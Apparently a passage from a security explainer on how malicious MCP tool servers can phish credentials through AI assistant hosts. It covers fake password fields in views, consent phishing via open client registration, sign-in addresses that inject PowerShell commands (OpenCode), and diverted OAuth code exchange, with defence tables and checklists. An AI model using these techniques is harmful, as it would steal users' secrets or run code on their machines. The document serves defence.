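Under the specification, SFSafariViewController, one of Apple's components for showing web pages on iPhones, meets the last rule, but WKWebView, which Claude's iPhone app uses for views, does not. WKWebView is a reasonable choice for showing a chart, but by the protocol's own standard, users shouldn't type passwords into it.

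The server's identity check prevents a less obvious attack. A dishonest Bugdesk customer could start connecting Codeharbor, then send the sign-in link to Mina instead of opening it. If she completed the sign-in, a server without this check would attach her Codeharbor access to that customer's account.

Since the July 2026 revision, a server can no longer start one of these requests on its own, according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, a page for its Ruby development kit. The server must put the request inside a result marked "input_required", and the host then repeats the original call with the user's answer. This stops a server from interrupting Mina at random, although a view could presumably still call a tool to start a request.

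Vercel, a web hosting company, confirms in its guide to the July text that the ban on asking for secrets in forms remains. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard based on that text, also requires programs to show the destination's host name and get consent before opening it. But hosts need only support one of the two modes, and Vercel warns that support varies. If Mina's editor supports only form mode, Bugdesk's developers have no compliant way to ask for a key through elicitation and may be tempted to add a field for it to their view.

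A malicious server can ignore the ban on requesting passwords, but in form mode the host can enforce it, because it receives the list of fields and can refuse one labelled "Password". The elicitation rules don't help with a password field in a view's own HTML, because the server has sent no elicitation request for the host to check.

URL mode also doesn't protect an API key from the server that requests it. If Mina types her Codeharbor key into a page at bugdesk.example, Bugdesk gets the key even though the address is correct. OAuth is better wherever the other service offers it, because Codeharbor limits what the token can do and Mina doesn't have to copy a powerful key.

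### What other defences stop and miss

Hosts, services and users can add other protections in case someone breaks the rule:

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and border drawn by the host | A view posing as the host or an unrelated service | A request for a key in the server's own name | Host makers |
| Area that no view can cover | A convincing copy of the host's own dialogs | Users who don't notice that the real area is elsewhere | Host makers |
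| Detecting password fields | Honest mistakes and crude copies | Disguised fields, and most requests for keys | Host makers |
| Passkeys | Reuse of a sign-in on the wrong site | Consent phishing, API keys and accounts that still accept a password | The service, then the user |
| Short-lived tokens | Long use of a stolen token | Theft of a password or long-lived key | The service |
| Limits on which servers show screens | Views from unknown servers | An approved server that a criminal takes over | Host makers and company administrators |

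A trusted area works only if it stays visible in every display mode. A host could reserve a strip at the top of the window, keep it there when a view goes full screen, and show its own sign-in prompts nowhere else. A web page can detect that the user has moved into an embedded frame, though not what they type there, so the host could then display "You are typing into a screen from Bugdesk" in the strip. People often overlook such signs, as the experiments with fake windows and apps showed, so the strip should supplement the ban on password fields rather than replace it.

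Scanning a view's template finds an ordinary password field, but misses one that the view builds later from data or a plain text field that replaces each letter with a dot. The loader shares the view's origin, so it could watch the page as it changes, but a script in the view could interfere with that check for the same reason. The host has a better chance of catching credentials in tool calls. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix, so the host can hold back a view's tool call if it contains one of these keys. A dishonest developer can get around this by scrambling the key first or sending it to a declared address instead.

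A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. The browser will use the key only on the site it was created for, so a panel on the view's domain can't obtain a sign-in that works at Codeharbor, and Mina has no password to type. However, if Codeharbor still accepts passwords as a fallback, the false panel can display a message that passkeys are unavailable and prompt for her password.

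Tokens should expire quickly and work for only one service. Since June 2025, hosts have had to name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token for another server. The receiving server must also check that the token was issued for it. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a flaw in the official TypeScript kit that let servers accept tokens issued for another service. To fix the flaw, which was published on 20 October 2026, developers have to both install the update and change a setting.

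Users lose less from limits on screens than it might seem, because a tool should still return text when the host doesn't draw its view. A host could therefore start every unreviewed server in text-only mode and let the user or her company's administrator turn on its screens later. Directory review has the weaknesses described earlier, but with this setting a criminal would at least have to do more than persuade someone to paste in a server's address.

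### Consent phishing on a genuine site

Moving the sign-in to a browser protects Mina's password but doesn't stop consent phishing, in which she approves an attacker's app on a genuine site. *Weaponize the MCP* explains why the usual protections fail and how MCP makes the attack easier.

A passkey doesn't help, since the user is signing in to the right site. PKCE also fails, because the attacker started the sign-in and knows the random code.

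Registration used to be an obstacle for attackers. Google, for example, asks developers for a company name, a domain, a privacy policy and contact details. But MCP hosts need to connect to services their makers have never dealt with, so many services let any program register itself automatically, a feature called dynamic client registration. The program supplies its own name and logo, so an attacker can register an app named "Bugdesk" within seconds, and register another if the service removes the first. Model Context Protocol treats such impersonation as a separate problem from the practical difficulties of open registration.

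Some services had further flaws that could let an attacker take over an account after one click. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes tool servers that presented all their clients to the underlying login service under a single identity and did not tie a sign-in to the browser session that began it. A malicious link could send the victim's authorization code to the attacker. The companies fixed these flaws in September 2025.

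More than a year later, the research group Salt Labs found similar problems at an unnamed social platform, payments company and cloud collaboration service. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports the findings, published on 1 December 2026. Each service allowed open registration and had a second weakness, such as a loose check on the return address, a consent request that another website could submit, or an earlier approval of an official AI integration that also counted for the attacker's app. Salt Labs did not report any actual attacks.

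Users can do little about flaws like these, because they can't refuse access if they never see a proper consent screen. The service has to compare return addresses exactly and ask for consent separately for each app. It can also limit self-registered apps to harmless permissions, which would reduce the damage if a user approves the wrong app.

The July revision deprecated open registration but kept it for compatibility. Under the preferred replacement, an app identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes the app's details. The attacker then needs a domain, which the service can show on the consent screen or block. This makes anonymous attacks harder, but criminals can still buy domains. *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a message on an IETF mailing list, quotes existing OAuth guidance that warns of phishing through correctly registered return addresses.

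### Sign-in addresses that ran commands

In October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that let a malicious tool server exploit the move to the browser for login. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), the tool server supplied the address of the login page, and on Windows OpenCode passed it to a helper program that opened the browser. The helper inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, Windows' command language, without making it safe. A malicious server could put its own command in the address, and that command would run with the developer's full access.

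The developer had to start the sign-in but did not have to type a password or approve anything further. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Linux system that runs inside it. Pillar Security rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

Checking that the address began with https would not have stopped the attack, which used an ordinary https address. Version 1.18.33 fixed the flaw on 28 September by updating the helper, a widely used package called open. A user of the package had reported its Windows behaviour as a risk in 2023. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Pillar Security advises starting the browser directly and passing the address as a separate argument, so that no command language interprets it.

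OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, published no security notice and requested no CVE number, so security scanners don't flag the old versions. Anomaly considers malicious tool servers outside its threat model. That position is hard to defend for a remote server, which has no access to the developer's machine unless the host gives it some. A server can also be harmless when the developer adds it and become malicious later under a new owner.

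Anomaly's developers had plenty of warning. In Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned*, researchers described the same fault in other programs, which they had reported between June and August 2025:

| Address from the server | Affected programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web address containing a command | Cherry Studio and Gemini CLI, on Windows | The command ran |
| Address of a file on the machine | VS Code and Windsurf | The file could run |
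| Address of a file on a network drive | VS Code | A remote file could run, sometimes after a warning |
| Address containing JavaScript | Smithery.ai, Lutra.ai, Glue.ai and MCP Inspector | A script ran in the program's own page |

Accepting only web addresses would have stopped the last three kinds. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* shows how a script running in the page of MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, could steal the token that protected a local helper process, then use that process to start programs. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* recorded the command flaw in another tool, openmcp-client, a VS Code plug-in for MCP developers.

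These failures mean that host developers must treat a sign-in address as untrusted input, just like a view's HTML, but the failures don't make a password field in a view any safer. A mistake here can do more damage than a fake panel, because an attacker who can run commands may take far more than one password.

### A real login page and a stolen code

An attacker can still steal Mina's credentials even if she does everything right in her browser. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes such a flaw in the official kit for building MCP programs in Python. The security company Cycode reported it, and the kit's maintainers released fixes on 7 September 2026.

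Suppose Mina uses an assistant built with the kit, and its maker has registered it with Codeharbor. A malicious tool server tells the assistant to sign in through Codeharbor but gives the attacker's address as the place to exchange the authorization code for a token. Mina sees the genuine Codeharbor page and approves. The assistant then sends the authorization code, its client secret and the PKCE code to the attacker, who can use them to get a token from Codeharbor. Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test.

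Mina can see in the browser which site she is giving her password to, but not where the assistant then sends the authorization code. Her password stays safe, and the token gives only the permissions she approved, but the client secret keeps working until the assistant's maker replaces it.

In versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the kit determines which login service it expects and refuses details that name another. Two of the kit's components sign in without a person, and developers using them must also name the expected service in a setting called "issuer". Without it, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing". The warning in version 1.30.0 is easy to miss because Python hides that type of message by default. Developers must also clear stored registrations from before the update.

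### Does the browser add too much friction?

A developer might reasonably object that Mina has to leave her editor, read an address, sign in and approve access, when typing a password into the form would take five seconds. The extra prompts may also add to her approval fatigue. Obsidian Security similarly says that users dismiss operating-system warnings out of "security fatigue".

This adds inconvenience, mostly during the first connection. If Mina is already signed in to Codeharbor, she only has to approve access. Bugdesk can then keep using its token without asking her again for every bug. In return, she gets an address bar and a working password manager, which will not offer her Codeharbor password if a malicious server sends her to a fake login page.

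The worry about habit is more serious, because consent phishing relies on people approving whatever appears. Hosts should therefore show these prompts only for new connections and make them complete. *Envade* (Luz, 2026) shows that VS Code's dialog for installing a tool server displayed five settings but silently installed five more, so even a careful reader would have approved the installation. One click on a malicious link could let an attacker run code.

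For Bugdesk's request, the host's prompt shows bugdesk.example, because that page checks who Mina is before sending her to Codeharbor. The prompt doesn't show the address where she signs in, so she still has to check that herself. Designers should make this limit clear to users.

On balance, logging in through the browser is worth the extra steps. Putting a password field in a legitimate form removes one prompt, but it also makes later fake password fields look normal.

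### A checklist

Host makers should take these steps, starting with the ones that prevent the most damage:

1. Accept only web addresses for sign-in, and open them in the user's browser without passing them through a command language.
2. Check that the login page and the address for exchanging codes belong to the expected login service, and tie stored credentials to that service.
3. Support URL mode, with the server's name and the full address in the prompt.
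4. Refuse form-mode fields that ask for secrets.
5. Keep the server's name visible outside every view, including full-screen ones.
6. Show only text from unreviewed servers until the user or an administrator allows their screens.

For server makers:

1. Remove every field for a password, code or key from views, including fields that the view builds from data.
2. Use OAuth with the fewest permissions that will do the job. If another service offers only API keys, collect the key on an https page through URL mode.
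3. Check that the person who completes a sign-in is the person who started it.
4. Accept only tokens issued for this server. If it also registers apps, match return addresses exactly and get consent for each app separately.

For users:

1. Don't type a password, code or key into a screen inside the conversation, whatever logo it shows.
2. Check the browser's address before signing in, and stop if the password manager doesn't recognise the site.
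3. Refuse a consent screen for a connection you didn't start, or one that asks for more than the task needs.
4. Keep the host up to date even when its maker has announced no security problem.
5. After typing a secret into a suspicious screen, change the password or cancel the key on the service's own site, end all open sessions and remove any unfamiliar apps from the account.
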